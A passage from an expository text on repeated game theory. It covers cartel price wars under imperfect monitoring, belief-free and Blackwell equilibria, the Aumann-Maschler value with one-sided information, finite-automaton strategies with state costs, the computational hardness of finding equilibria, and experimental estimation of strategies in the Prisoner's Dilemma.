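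Green and Porter think the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fits their model well. Their example uses parameters close to Porter's estimates for that industry. With weekly prices, a normal week triggers a price war with probability 0.025, and the war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. In this model the cartel depends on these wars, which economists had usually read as a sign that a cartel was breaking down.

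Levin (2006) points out in *Repeated Games II* that firms can make price wars rarer by lowering the trigger price, but that this makes overproducing more tempting. Patience cannot remove the loss either. In the example with good and bad signals, $S$ must be at least 10/3, so this kind of strategy never gives the players more than 1.75 each, however high δ is. No other strategy can give them exactly 2 each. To average 2, they would have to cooperate in every round after every signal, so nothing would deter them from defecting.

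Levin explains that the loss can shrink almost to nothing when signals help to identify who deviated. The players can then shift payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of punishing everyone, and a folk theorem by Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin (1994) covers such cases. In Green and Porter's market, the price depends only on total output, so a low price points to nobody in particular. (The self-generation method extends to public signals, with a promised payoff for each signal instead of each combination of actions.)

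### Lotteries and statistical tests

Players can sometimes make a public signal more informative by randomizing. Cavounidis and colleagues consider a signal that is bad with probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both defect. With the payoffs used here, and punishments that fall on both players alike, the players cannot cooperate with certainty. If the other player cooperates, a defection only doubles the probability of a bad signal, and the punishments needed to deter it would cancel the whole gain from cooperating.

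Now let each player defect with probability 0.1. A player's own defection then raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.11 to 0.27, because the other player sometimes defects in the same round. Each player can get an average payoff of 1.11 this way if δ is high enough. But the punishment must be set exactly for each δ, because it has to keep both actions equally good. If a public lottery decides whether a bad signal leads to permanent defection, the probability that it does must be 0.56 at δ = 0.99 and 0.85 at δ = 0.985.

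Lotteries create another problem even when players see every action, because nobody sees the probabilities behind an action. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players test statistically whether the others are keeping to the agreed lottery. If a test rejects compliance for any player, all players switch to a one-shot equilibrium forever. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions when clean behaviour has become too unlikely.

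In the first version, players keep a running score for each player, starting at 1. After every round they multiply it by

$$\frac{\text{estimated probability of the action just played}}{\text{agreed probability of that action}}.$$

With two actions, the estimate is (times the action was played before + 1)/(rounds before + 2). The score of a player who keeps to the agreement does not rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40. If each of two players punishes the other when the other's score reaches 40, the probability of ever punishing by mistake is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

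Suppose the agreement is to cooperate with probability 1/2. After $n$ defections in a row, a player's score is $2^n/(n+1)$, which first exceeds 40 at $n = 9$. Smaller deviations take longer to detect, so players must be more patient.

A good record delays detection too. A player who has cooperated ten times and defected ten times needs 21 more defections in a row to reach 40. For this reason, the strategies are only an approximate Nash equilibrium and are not subgame perfect. Capitaine and colleagues prove the result only for deviations that use the same lottery in every round.

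Their second version divides the game into blocks of rounds and compares the action frequencies in each block with the agreed probabilities. Earlier blocks don't count, so a player can't build up a good record and then exploit it. The strategies form an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium at all but a few unlikely histories, and this holds against every kind of deviation. A player can still shift the frequencies slightly, or play the most profitable actions early in a block, but gains little from either.

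The drawback is that mistakes accumulate. If each block has a 1% probability of a false alarm, players who all keep to the agreement will start punishing after 100 blocks on average, and in an endless game they are certain to do so eventually.

### When players share no history

With a public signal, everyone knows when a punishment is due. According to Sugaya (2012), this common knowledge lets players coordinate their punishments. With private signals, each player sees something different and does not know what the others saw.

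Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each get a private signal of the other's action. Each signal is right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent. Each player plans to cooperate until they get a signal of defection, then defect forever. Player 1 gets such a signal after round one.

Player 1 expected player 2 to cooperate, so the signal must be an error. It also gives player 1 no information about player 2's signal, which was correct with probability 0.9, so player 2 will probably cooperate again. Let δ = 0.9 and suppose, for simplicity, that the players see all actions from round two on. Player 1 then gets an average of 1.89 by cooperating and 1.18 by starting the punishment, so ignoring the signal is better. Player 2 would reason the same way. But if both ignore their signals, defecting goes unpunished, and the plan fails.

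Cavounidis and colleagues trace the general argument to Hitoshi Matsushima's 1991 work. If signals are independent in this way, a player's signal carries no information about what the others will do next. The signal can affect the player's choice only if the player is indifferent between actions, so any equilibrium that departs from one-shot play needs indifferent players.

The payoffs used here allow such an equilibrium. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Both players cooperate in round one. From then on, each cooperates for certain after a signal of cooperation, and with probability 0.306 after a signal of defection. By cooperating now, a player raises the probability that the other cooperates in the next round by 0.8 × 0.694 = 0.556. At δ = 0.9, this adds 0.9 × 2 × 0.556 = 1 to the player's expected discounted payoff, which exactly offsets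 the 1 lost by cooperating.

Each player is therefore indifferent after every history, whatever the other has seen, and so is willing to follow the plan. Both players receive an average payoff of 1.875. Tit-for-tat at δ = 1/2 works the same way when there are no errors.

Game theorists call such equilibria belief-free because players don't need to form beliefs about each other's signals. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) notes that folk theorems for private signals without communication usually rely on equilibria in which players are indifferent, such as belief-free equilibria.

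Communication gives players another way to coordinate. Awaya and Krishna show in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that without it, equilibrium payoffs stay within a set that they calculate from the one-shot game. The set contains the payoffs of lotteries over joint actions from which no player could gain more than ε by committing in advance to a single action, where ε depends on δ and the quality of the signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits to defecting gains 1 whenever the lottery would have had them cooperate, so each can cooperate with probability at most ε. They also identify conditions under which players who can exchange messages reach nearly efficient payoffs outside this set, even though the messages do not directly affect payoffs and bind nobody.

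*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who observe and talk only to their neighbours in a network. In this setting, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning it stays connected when any one player is removed. Otherwise some player is the only link between two parts of the network, and news of a deviation in one part can reach the other only through that player.

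### Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

The belief-free equilibrium above works only at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.91, cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by 1 and raises their discounted future payoff by 1.011, so both players would rather cooperate after every signal, and neither would punish.

Cavounidis and colleagues exclude such cases through their definition of a Blackwell equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold below 1, even if the players have different discount factors. The name comes from David Blackwell's similar criterion for one-person decisions. Grim trigger is a Blackwell equilibrium when players see all actions, because it is an equilibrium at every δ of at least 1/2.

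The definition restricts lotteries severely. Suppose a player is indifferent between two actions, and write the difference between their payoffs as a sum over rounds:

$$f(\delta) = d_0 + d_1\delta + d_2\delta^2 + \cdots$$

Here $d_0$ is the difference in the current round, $d_1$ the difference one round later, and so on. In a Blackwell equilibrium, $f$ must be zero throughout an interval of discount factors, which is possible only if every difference is zero, including $d_0$. Players can therefore randomize only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round. In the belief-free example, $f(\delta) = -1 + \tfrac{10}{9}\delta$, which is zero only at $\delta = 0.9$.

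When actions are visible, this affects little more than punishments that need lotteries. With noisy public signals and no public lottery, in almost all games the players can use only pure actions or one-shot equilibria. With private signals, the restriction can rule out everything except the one-shot equilibrium. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that every Blackwell equilibrium repeats the one-shot equilibrium in each round if three conditions hold:

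- **No ties.** Whatever lotteries the others use, a player never gets the same current payoff from all the actions in a lottery of their own.
- **Independent signals.** Once the actions are given, one player's signal carries no information about another's.
- **Full support.** Every signal is possible after every combination of actions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the first condition, since defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. The condition also implies that the stage game has only one equilibrium, in pure strategies.

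The result holds because no player's action can depend on chance or on a signal in any round. In the first round where one did, all earlier play would have been fixed in advance, so a player's signals would carry no information about the others' next actions. A player who acted differently after different signals would therefore have to be indifferent between those actions. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the actions would then have to give the same payoff in that round, which the first condition rules out. The players therefore follow a fixed plan, which is an equilibrium only if it prescribes a one-shot equilibrium in every round.

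The conclusion can fail if the first condition does. In this game, each player chooses Hawk or Dove.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Dove** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The one-shot equilibria are (Hawk, Dove), (Dove, Hawk) and a mixed one, in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/2 and gets 2.5 on average. In the mixed equilibrium both actions give the same expected payoff, so the first condition fails. Mutual Dove is not an equilibrium, because a player could switch to Hawk and get 5 instead of 4.

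The players nevertheless choose Dove in every odd round. Their private signals are right with probability 0.9. In even rounds, a player chooses Hawk after a Hawk signal, and chooses Hawk with probability 4/9 after a Dove signal. If nobody deviated, each player therefore chooses Hawk with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1/2. The other player is then indifferent between Hawk and Dove, and so is willing to follow the plan.

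If a player deviates to Hawk in an odd round, the other will choose Hawk in the next round with probability 17/18. The deviator's best reply is Dove, which gives 7/6 instead of 2.5. Not deviating is optimal if

$$4 + 2.5\,\delta \ge 5 + \tfrac{7}{6}\delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The paper gives the threshold as 18/23, but the value calculated from its payoffs is 3/4. The strategies are an equilibrium at every δ of at least 3/4, so they form a Blackwell equilibrium, and the players get higher payoffs than in the mixed one-shot equilibrium.

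Cavounidis and colleagues concede that independent signals are a special case. They leave open how much the Blackwell criterion restricts play under private signals in general.

### When one player knows more about the game

Players may also be unsure which game they are playing. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed zero-sum games in which only one player knows the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents their theory with a simple example in which a coin toss decides between two games and only the row player learns the result. The table gives the row player's payoff, which equals the column player's loss.

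| | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two players repeat the same game and see each other's actions, but the column player never sees the payoffs. Both care about the long-run average payoff.

In a single round, the row player should choose top in game A and bottom in game B. The column player can only guess which game it is, so the row player's expected payoff is 1/2. But if the game continues, the column player can identify the game from the row player's choice. They then choose right in game A and left in game B, so the row player gets 0 in every later round.

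The row player does better by ignoring the information and tossing a coin between top and bottom in every round. This gives an expected payoff of 1/4 per round, whichever column the other player chooses, which is also the most the row player can guarantee in the long run. If the last round is known, the row player can toss a coin until then and use the information only in that round, which gives an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T) over T rounds. Renault's general bound limits the average in this game to 1/4 + 1/√T, so the information adds almost nothing to the average in a long game. With discounting, using the information at once gives an average of (1 − δ)/2, which exceeds 1/4 only if δ is below 1/2.

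Repetition therefore lowers the equilibrium payoff here, unlike in a zero-sum game where both players know the payoffs. The row player's concern is similar to that of the player who imitates tit-for-tat to hide their type.

Hiding everything is not always best. Let $p$ be the column player's belief that the game is A, and let $u(p)$ be the value of the one-shot game in which neither player knows the answer. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is cav $u(p)$, where cav $u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. Equivalently,

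$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max \sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s = p.$$

Here the informed player sends a signal at the start that moves the other player's belief to $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, then plays the rest of the game without using the private information. Weighted by these probabilities, the new beliefs must average to the original one, and the informed player can produce any set of beliefs that does.

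In the example, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is concave, so the row player should reveal nothing. If the row player's payoff is instead −1 in the bottom-right cell of A and the top-left cell of B, and 0 elsewhere, then $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, whose smallest concave upper bound is 0. The row player gets 0 by always choosing top in A and bottom in B, and loses nothing by revealing the game.

Sometimes the best choice is to reveal part of the information, as in another of Renault's examples.

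| | A, left | A, middle | A, right | B, left | B, middle | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the row player reveals which game is being played, the column player chooses middle in A and left in B, and the payoff is 0. If the row player reveals nothing, the column player chooses right, and the row player still can't average more than 0.

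But the row player can pick one row at the start and play it forever, choosing top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. A column player who sees top then assigns probability 3/4 to game A. Under that belief, the three columns give the row player expected payoffs of 3, 1 and 1. If the row player picks bottom, they give 1, 3 and 1. The row player therefore gets at least 1 per round.

The informed player can't do better than cav $u$. The other player's belief always stays between 0 and 1, and on average the belief after each round equals the belief before it, so it eventually settles. From then on the informed player plays almost as if they had no information, and gets at most about $u$ at the final belief. The possible final beliefs average to the initial belief $p$, so the informed player's average payoff is at most cav $u(p)$.

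*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to other long-run criteria, such as how often a payoff exceeds a threshold. The criterion must not depend on any finite number of rounds, which excludes discounted payoffs. The informed player can still guarantee exactly cav $u(p)$ and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the uninformed player may be unable to hold the informed player to that amount without knowing the informed player's strategy, and then the game has no value.

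The same can happen with ordinary long-run averages if each player has private information. Renault cites an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which the first player can guarantee at most −1/4, while the second cannot guarantee keeping the first player's payoff below 0.

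## Storing and computing a strategy

A grim-trigger player has an instruction for infinitely many histories but only has to remember whether anyone has defected. Most of the strategies discussed so far are just as easy to store, because players who follow them treat large groups of histories alike. The amount of memory a strategy requires can affect which equilibria survive. For some games, nobody knows a fast way to find an equilibrium.

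### Strategies as machines

Game theorists usually model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton. It has a finite list of states, one of them the starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the other player's action. These are the automata for grim trigger and tit-for-tat:

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
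|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | c (start) | C | c | d |
| | d | D | d | d |
| Tit-for-tat | c (start) | C | c | d |
| | d | D | c | d |

The two machines differ in a single entry, the one that says whether the player ever forgives.

Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, finds how many states a strategy needs by counting the different strategies that can remain after some stretch of play. Grim trigger always continues as either grim trigger or constant defection, so it needs two states. Rasmussen's strategy of defecting until the opponent has cooperated ten times and then always cooperating needs eleven. Defecting whenever the opponent has defected in more than half of the rounds so far requires a count that can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can carry out that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, machines with one or two states can carry out only 26 different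 strategies.

Like the eight short plans for the two-round game, these machines ignore the player's own past actions. They are enough for Nash equilibrium, but to test subgame perfection we need machines whose next state depends on both players' actions. The table of promises that produced the payoffs (1.125, 2.4375) was a machine of this kind with four states.

When two machines with $m_1$ and $m_2$ states play each other, there are only $m_1 \times m_2$ combinations of states, so play eventually cycles. Most work on automata uses the average payoff over this cycle, without discounting, so the opening rounds don't affect a player's payoff.

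### When states cost something

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, supposes that each state of a player's machine very slightly lowers the player's payoff in every round, whether or not the player uses that state. The reduction only breaks ties, so players want the highest average payoff and, among machines that give it, the one with the fewest states.

This is enough to rule out grim trigger as an equilibrium. Two grim-trigger players always cooperate, so neither machine ever enters state d. Player 1 can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, still get 2 per round, and avoid the fee for the second state. Player 2 can then defect in every round, which also takes one state and yields 3 per round. Player 1's best reply is constant defection, which leaves both players with 1 per round. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason, as do the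 usual folk-theorem strategies, whose punishments are never used on the equilibrium path.

Some cooperation is still possible when each state in a player's automaton lowers that player's payoff by an arbitrarily small amount. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) shows that in symmetric games with two actions, every Nash equilibrium payoff pair then lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves two line segments: the mixtures of (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the mixtures of (3, 0) and (0, 3) that give each player at least 1. If states don't lower payoffs, the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole quadrilateral allowed by the minmax bound (strictly, only its points with rational weights).

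### Defect first, then cooperate

To keep a punishment state, the players have to use it. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, study machines that defect for $N$ rounds and cooperate from then on. They subtract a cost λ for each state from the player's average payoff, so the fee no longer just breaks ties. For $N = 2$ the machine is:

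| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ (start) | D | d₁ | d₂ |
| d₂ | D | d₁ | c |
| c | C | c | d₁ |

Two players who use this machine defect twice and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 2 − 3λ after costs. If one player defects during the cooperative phase, the other's machine returns to d₁ and the two opening rounds start again.

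No machine can average more than 2 against this one, so a player can gain only by saving states. With two states, a player can't get through the opening. The player must defect exactly twice while seeing D both times, and a machine with only one defecting state either switches to C after one round or never does. The best small machine is constant defection, which gets 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3 and so on, an average of 5/3 − λ. The longer machine is at least as good when

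$$2 - 3\lambda \ge \tfrac{5}{3} - \lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The same comparison for other values of $N$ gives a limit of $(N-1)/(N(N+1))$.

| Opening rounds of defection | States | Average from always defecting against the machine, before costs | Highest cost per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.4 | 3/20 |

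A single round of defection is not enough with these payoffs, because alternating between 3 and 1 yields as much as steady cooperation. Longer openings are a stronger deterrent but need more states.

Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other machines do better, so 1/6 is the highest cost at which two players can cooperate in a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses Rubinstein and Abreu's result that a player never needs more states than the opponent has. The best reply takes the shortest route through the opponent's states to the most profitable loop and then repeats that loop forever, so it visits each state at most once before repeating any. Both machines in an equilibrium therefore have the same number of states, $n$. Muhammad and Joseph then show that a player who always defects faces cooperation at least once every $n$ rounds and so averages at least $1 + 2/n$. Comparing $2 - n\lambda$ with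 $1 + 2/n - \lambda$ gives the limits in the table.

In these equilibria, the players start with the one-shot equilibrium action and then never play it again. The opening rounds benefit them only by giving them a reason to keep the states that make cooperation safe.

### Replacing the machine during play

That reason no longer applies after the opening. After round two, each player could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, which would leave future play unchanged and save 2λ. Rubinstein therefore uses a stricter test, semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player wants to replace their machine at any point along the path, not just at the start.

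Mutual cooperation fails this test at every positive cost. Once the players have settled into cooperation, each would reduce their machine to a single cooperating state. Two such machines aren't an equilibrium either, because each player would rather defect. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people don't use regularly.

A threat can pass the stricter test if the states that carry it out also have a job in normal play. Suppose a player's machine has two states. After cooperating in state c it always moves to d. After defecting in state d it moves to c if the other player cooperated, and otherwise stays in d. If player 1 starts in c and player 2 in d, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 each. A player who refuses to cooperate when it is their turn meets another defection in the next round. Switching to either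 one-state machine would give an average of 1, so the players keep the alternating machines when

$$1.5 - 2\lambda \ge 1 - \lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This arrangement gives a lower payoff than mutual cooperation, but it can be sustained at costs three times as high. When the cost per state is above 1/2, the only semi-perfect equilibrium is constant defection by both players. For ordinary Nash equilibrium, Muhammad and Joseph prove this only for costs above 1, and they conjecture that the true limit is also 1/2.

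Rubinstein had already shown that a semi-perfect equilibrium can end only in a cycle of constant defection or turns of this kind. If player 1 changed action between two rounds while player 2 repeated theirs, player 2 would be using a state just to count. Player 2 could drop that state and watch for player 1's change instead. The players must therefore change actions at the same time, which confines the cycle to one diagonal of the table. Rubinstein then found a profitable deviation from any main-diagonal cycle that includes cooperation.

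These conclusions depend on how one measures complexity. Rubinstein calls counting states naive and suggests that transitions might count too. Muhammad and Joseph cite work by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram that counts transitions and finds that players choose the one-shot equilibrium in every round. By contrast, Hernández and Solan (*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, 2014) show that a folk theorem holds again if memory is costly and players can randomize over machines.

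### Too little memory to count the rounds

Limits on memory can make cooperation possible when players know the last round. The backward induction argument begins with a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects, which requires keeping track of the rounds.

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts 100 rounds without discounting and each player can use any machine with at most 99 states. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium. Cooperating throughout gives each a total of 200. A player can get more against tit-for-tat only by cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting, which gives 201. Defecting earlier gives at most 200. During the 99 rounds of cooperation, the player's machine receives the same input, C, every time. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never reach the defection. It therefore needs 100 states, one more than the limit.

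Abraham Neyman proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both players' limits lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, some equilibrium in lotteries over machines gives each player a payoff within $1/k$ of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With $k = 3$, the machines may have as many as $T^3$ states, far more than counting the rounds requires. In the proof, players must remember something complicated early in the game, which leaves too few states for counting the rounds.

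Memory limits stop mattering when machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds. In a ten-round game, the opponent's earlier moves can form 1,023 different sequences. A machine with a state for each sequence can carry out any plan, so the game has its usual equilibrium payoffs.

Limited memory also affects zero-sum games, where repetition otherwise changes nothing. In the earlier coin-matching game, player 1 wants the coins to match. Player 1 picks a machine at random, but each machine is deterministic, so a big enough machine for player 2 can go through the possible patterns until it finds the one player 1 is using, and then win every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that player 2's machine must be exponentially bigger to do this. If player 1's machine has $n$ states and player 2's has more than about $2^n$, player 1's average payoff falls towards −1 as $n$ grows. If player 2's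 advantage is less than exponential, player 1 can still get close to the usual average of 0.

### Finding an equilibrium

Rubinstein's fee applies to running a strategy but not to finding one. One way to find an equilibrium of a repeated game is to find a one-shot equilibrium and repeat it. However, nobody knows a fast general method for finding a one-shot equilibrium, even with two players. The problem is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist but seem hard to find.

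Repetition makes the two-player problem easier. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, give a method for average payoffs whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the payoff table. It builds on the folk theorem:

1. Compute each player's minmax payoff. With two players, this amounts to solving a zero-sum game, for which fast methods exist.
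2. Choose a schedule of actions that pays both players at least that much on average.
3. Deter deviations with the threat of the minmax punishment.

The resulting strategies are finite automata. Players can therefore find an equilibrium of the repeated game quickly even when they can't find a one-shot equilibrium. (The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, so the players need not be willing to carry out the threat.)

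With three or more players, step 1 already fails. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* using a colouring problem, which asks whether three colours are enough to give every two linked points in a network of $n$ points different colours. No fast method is known for solving it. In their game, players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour for it. Player 3 wins 1 by guessing the point that one of them named, or if their answers contradict each other, for instance by giving linked points the same colour. If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can follow it, pick points at random and hold player 3 to $1/n$. If none exists, player 3 can always get at least $1/n + 1/(3n^2)$. For ten points these values are 0.1 and about 0.103, so computing player 3's minmax payoff accurately enough to tell them apart would solve the colouring problem.

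Borgs and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium can be hard even by methods that don't require the minmax payoffs. Their proof adds a "kibitzer" to an ordinary two-player game. In each round the kibitzer names one of the two players and an alternative action. That player pays the kibitzer the amount they would have gained by switching to the alternative, or receives the amount they would have lost. There are no other payoffs. If two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the kibitzer can name player 1 and D, and collect 3 − 2 = 1.

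Each player in the repeated three-player game can secure an average payoff of at least 0, and the payoffs always add up to 0, so in any equilibrium all three average exactly 0. The kibitzer must therefore have no profitable suggestion in any round on the equilibrium path, which is possible only if the other two play a one-shot equilibrium of the original game in every such round. A fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also find one-shot equilibria of two-player games, and the same holds for approximate equilibria. Borgs and colleagues conclude that if finding one-shot equilibria is as hard as it seems, no fast all-purpose strategy can always be a best reply to itself in games with three or more players.

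Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman reply in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the difficulty depends on how one models the players. In Borgs's model, a machine computes its lottery in every round from the public history alone, so it can't keep a secret. Halpern and colleagues let machines keep private information from round to round, and assume that all players, including deviators, have limited computing power. If public-key encryption is secure, the punishers can send each other a secret that the deviator can't read, and use it to randomize together. The harshest punishment of this kind is easy to compute, and so is an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. The method also works for larger groups in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others.

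### Strategies that look back one round

A player facing a fixed strategy has a one-person problem that reinforcement learning researchers call a Markov decision process, in which each choice depends on the current state and leads to a new one. If every history counts as a separate state, the Prisoner's Dilemma has 1,048,576 states after ten rounds, and four times as many after each further round. If the opponent uses a machine with five states, the player only needs to know which of the five it is in. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct only while their strategies stay fixed, so it fails when everyone is learning at once.

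A common way to keep the problem small is to study memory-one strategies, in which a player's next action, or lottery over actions, depends only on the last round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, apart from the first move, such a strategy is described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. A reactive strategy depends only on the opponent's last action, so it needs two. Tit-for-tat is a reactive strategy that cooperates with probability 1 after the opponent cooperates and 0 after the opponent defects.

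A memory-one player's opponents may use any strategy, but Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) explain in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that at least one best reply is always a deterministic memory-one strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only 16 of these to check, compared with 65,536 deterministic strategies if players remembered two rounds.

For reactive strategies in additive games, checking the constant strategies is enough. A game is additive if each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the other's. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is additive, because cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Let $p$ be the probability that a player cooperates after the other has cooperated, and $q$ the probability after a defection. Without discounting, constant cooperation against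 this player averages $2p$ and constant defection averages $1 + 2q$. Lesigang and colleagues' theorem then gives every equilibrium in which both players use the same reactive strategy:

| What the two players end up doing | Conditions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only cooperating | $p = 1$ and $q \le 1/2$ | 2 |
| Only defecting | $q = 0$ and $p \le 1/2$ | 1 |
| Both | $p = q + 1/2$ | $2p$, between 1 and 2 |

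The first row includes tit-for-tat, as long as both players start by cooperating. The second row includes constant defection. In the third row, the opponent earns the same payoff from every strategy and so has no reason to deviate. The belief-free equilibrium for private signals relies on the same indifference, but its gap between the two probabilities must also make up for discounting and errors.

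With more actions, the conditions remain linear, and there is at most one class of equilibria for each set of actions players might end up using. Lesigang and colleagues simulated a population of 100 that learned by imitation in a game with a third, moderately cooperative action. Equilibria in which players settled on one action were the most common. Equilibria that made the opponent indifferent between all actions rarely lasted, because new strategies invaded them easily.

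One round of memory is also enough to control the relationship between the two players' payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies enforce such a relationship whatever the opponent does. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, show that if a player can enforce a given relationship with some strategy, however complicated, they can enforce it with one that uses only the opponent's last action and their own last lottery. Linear programming, a standard fast method, can be used to check whether such a strategy exists and how high δ must be.

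For example, player 1 may want twice player 2's gain over mutual defection. Let $x$ and $y$ be the discounted shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Their average gains are then $2y - x$ and $2x - y$, and the first is twice the second when $x = 0.8y$. Player 1 can guarantee this by opening with D, always defecting after player 2 defects, and cooperating with probability $0.8/\delta$ after player 2 cooperates. A probability can't exceed 1, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.8. Guaranteeing equal payoffs would require a probability of $1/\delta$, which is possible only without discounting, and the strategy is then tit-for-tat.

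Player 2's best reply to the unequal version is to cooperate in every round, which gives player 2 an average of 1.6 and player 1 an average of 2.2. But if both players use the unequal version, they never cooperate and get 1 each, so this is not an equilibrium.

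## Inferring strategies from observed play

An observer of a repeated game sees only the players' actions. Unbroken cooperation, for example, fits grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate equally well. Like a one-shot equilibrium, a record of play does not determine what the players would have done after histories that never occurred.

To tell the three strategies apart, an observer needs to see a defection and what follows it. Suppose the opponent defects only in round two.

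| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D |

If the opponent defects in round two and cooperates in round three, tit-for-tat and grim trigger first differ in round four, when tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. Against an opponent who always defects, they never differ. If play continues after each round with probability 1/2, only one game in eight reaches round four.

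Counting how often players cooperate after each outcome of the previous round does not identify their strategies. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out that this method excludes strategies with a longer memory. It also ignores that the opponent's last action was partly a response to what the player did earlier. People who infer strategies from a record of play tend to see threats in it. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects built small automata to fit given histories, and when several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to pick one that punishes.

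Experimenters can estimate which mixture of strategies best explains many games, or they can ask players for their strategies directly.

### Estimating shares of strategies

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money. After each round a computer decided at random whether to continue, with a probability, known to the subjects, of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. Subjects played between 23 and 77 repeated games, each with a new random partner. In each round, a lone defector earned 50 points and the exploited player 12. Each player earned 25 points if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, if both cooperated.

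They estimated the strategies as follows:

1. List some candidate strategies. They used always-defect, always-cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, a trigger strategy that punishes for only two rounds, and "win-stay, lose-shift", the strategy of cooperating after rounds in which both players chose the same action.
2. Assume that each subject follows one candidate $s$ in all games, and in each round makes the choice it prescribes with probability β and the other choice by mistake.
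3. Count the choices of subject $i$ that agree with $s$, $n_i(s)$, and those that don't, $m_i(s)$. If the subject follows $s$, the probability of these choices is $\beta^{n_i(s)}(1-\beta)^{m_i(s)}$.
4. Find the shares $\phi_s$ and the value of β that make the choices of all subjects together as probable as possible, by maximizing

$$\sum_i \ln \Big( \sum_s \phi_s\, \beta^{n_i(s)} (1-\beta)^{m_i(s)} \Big).$$

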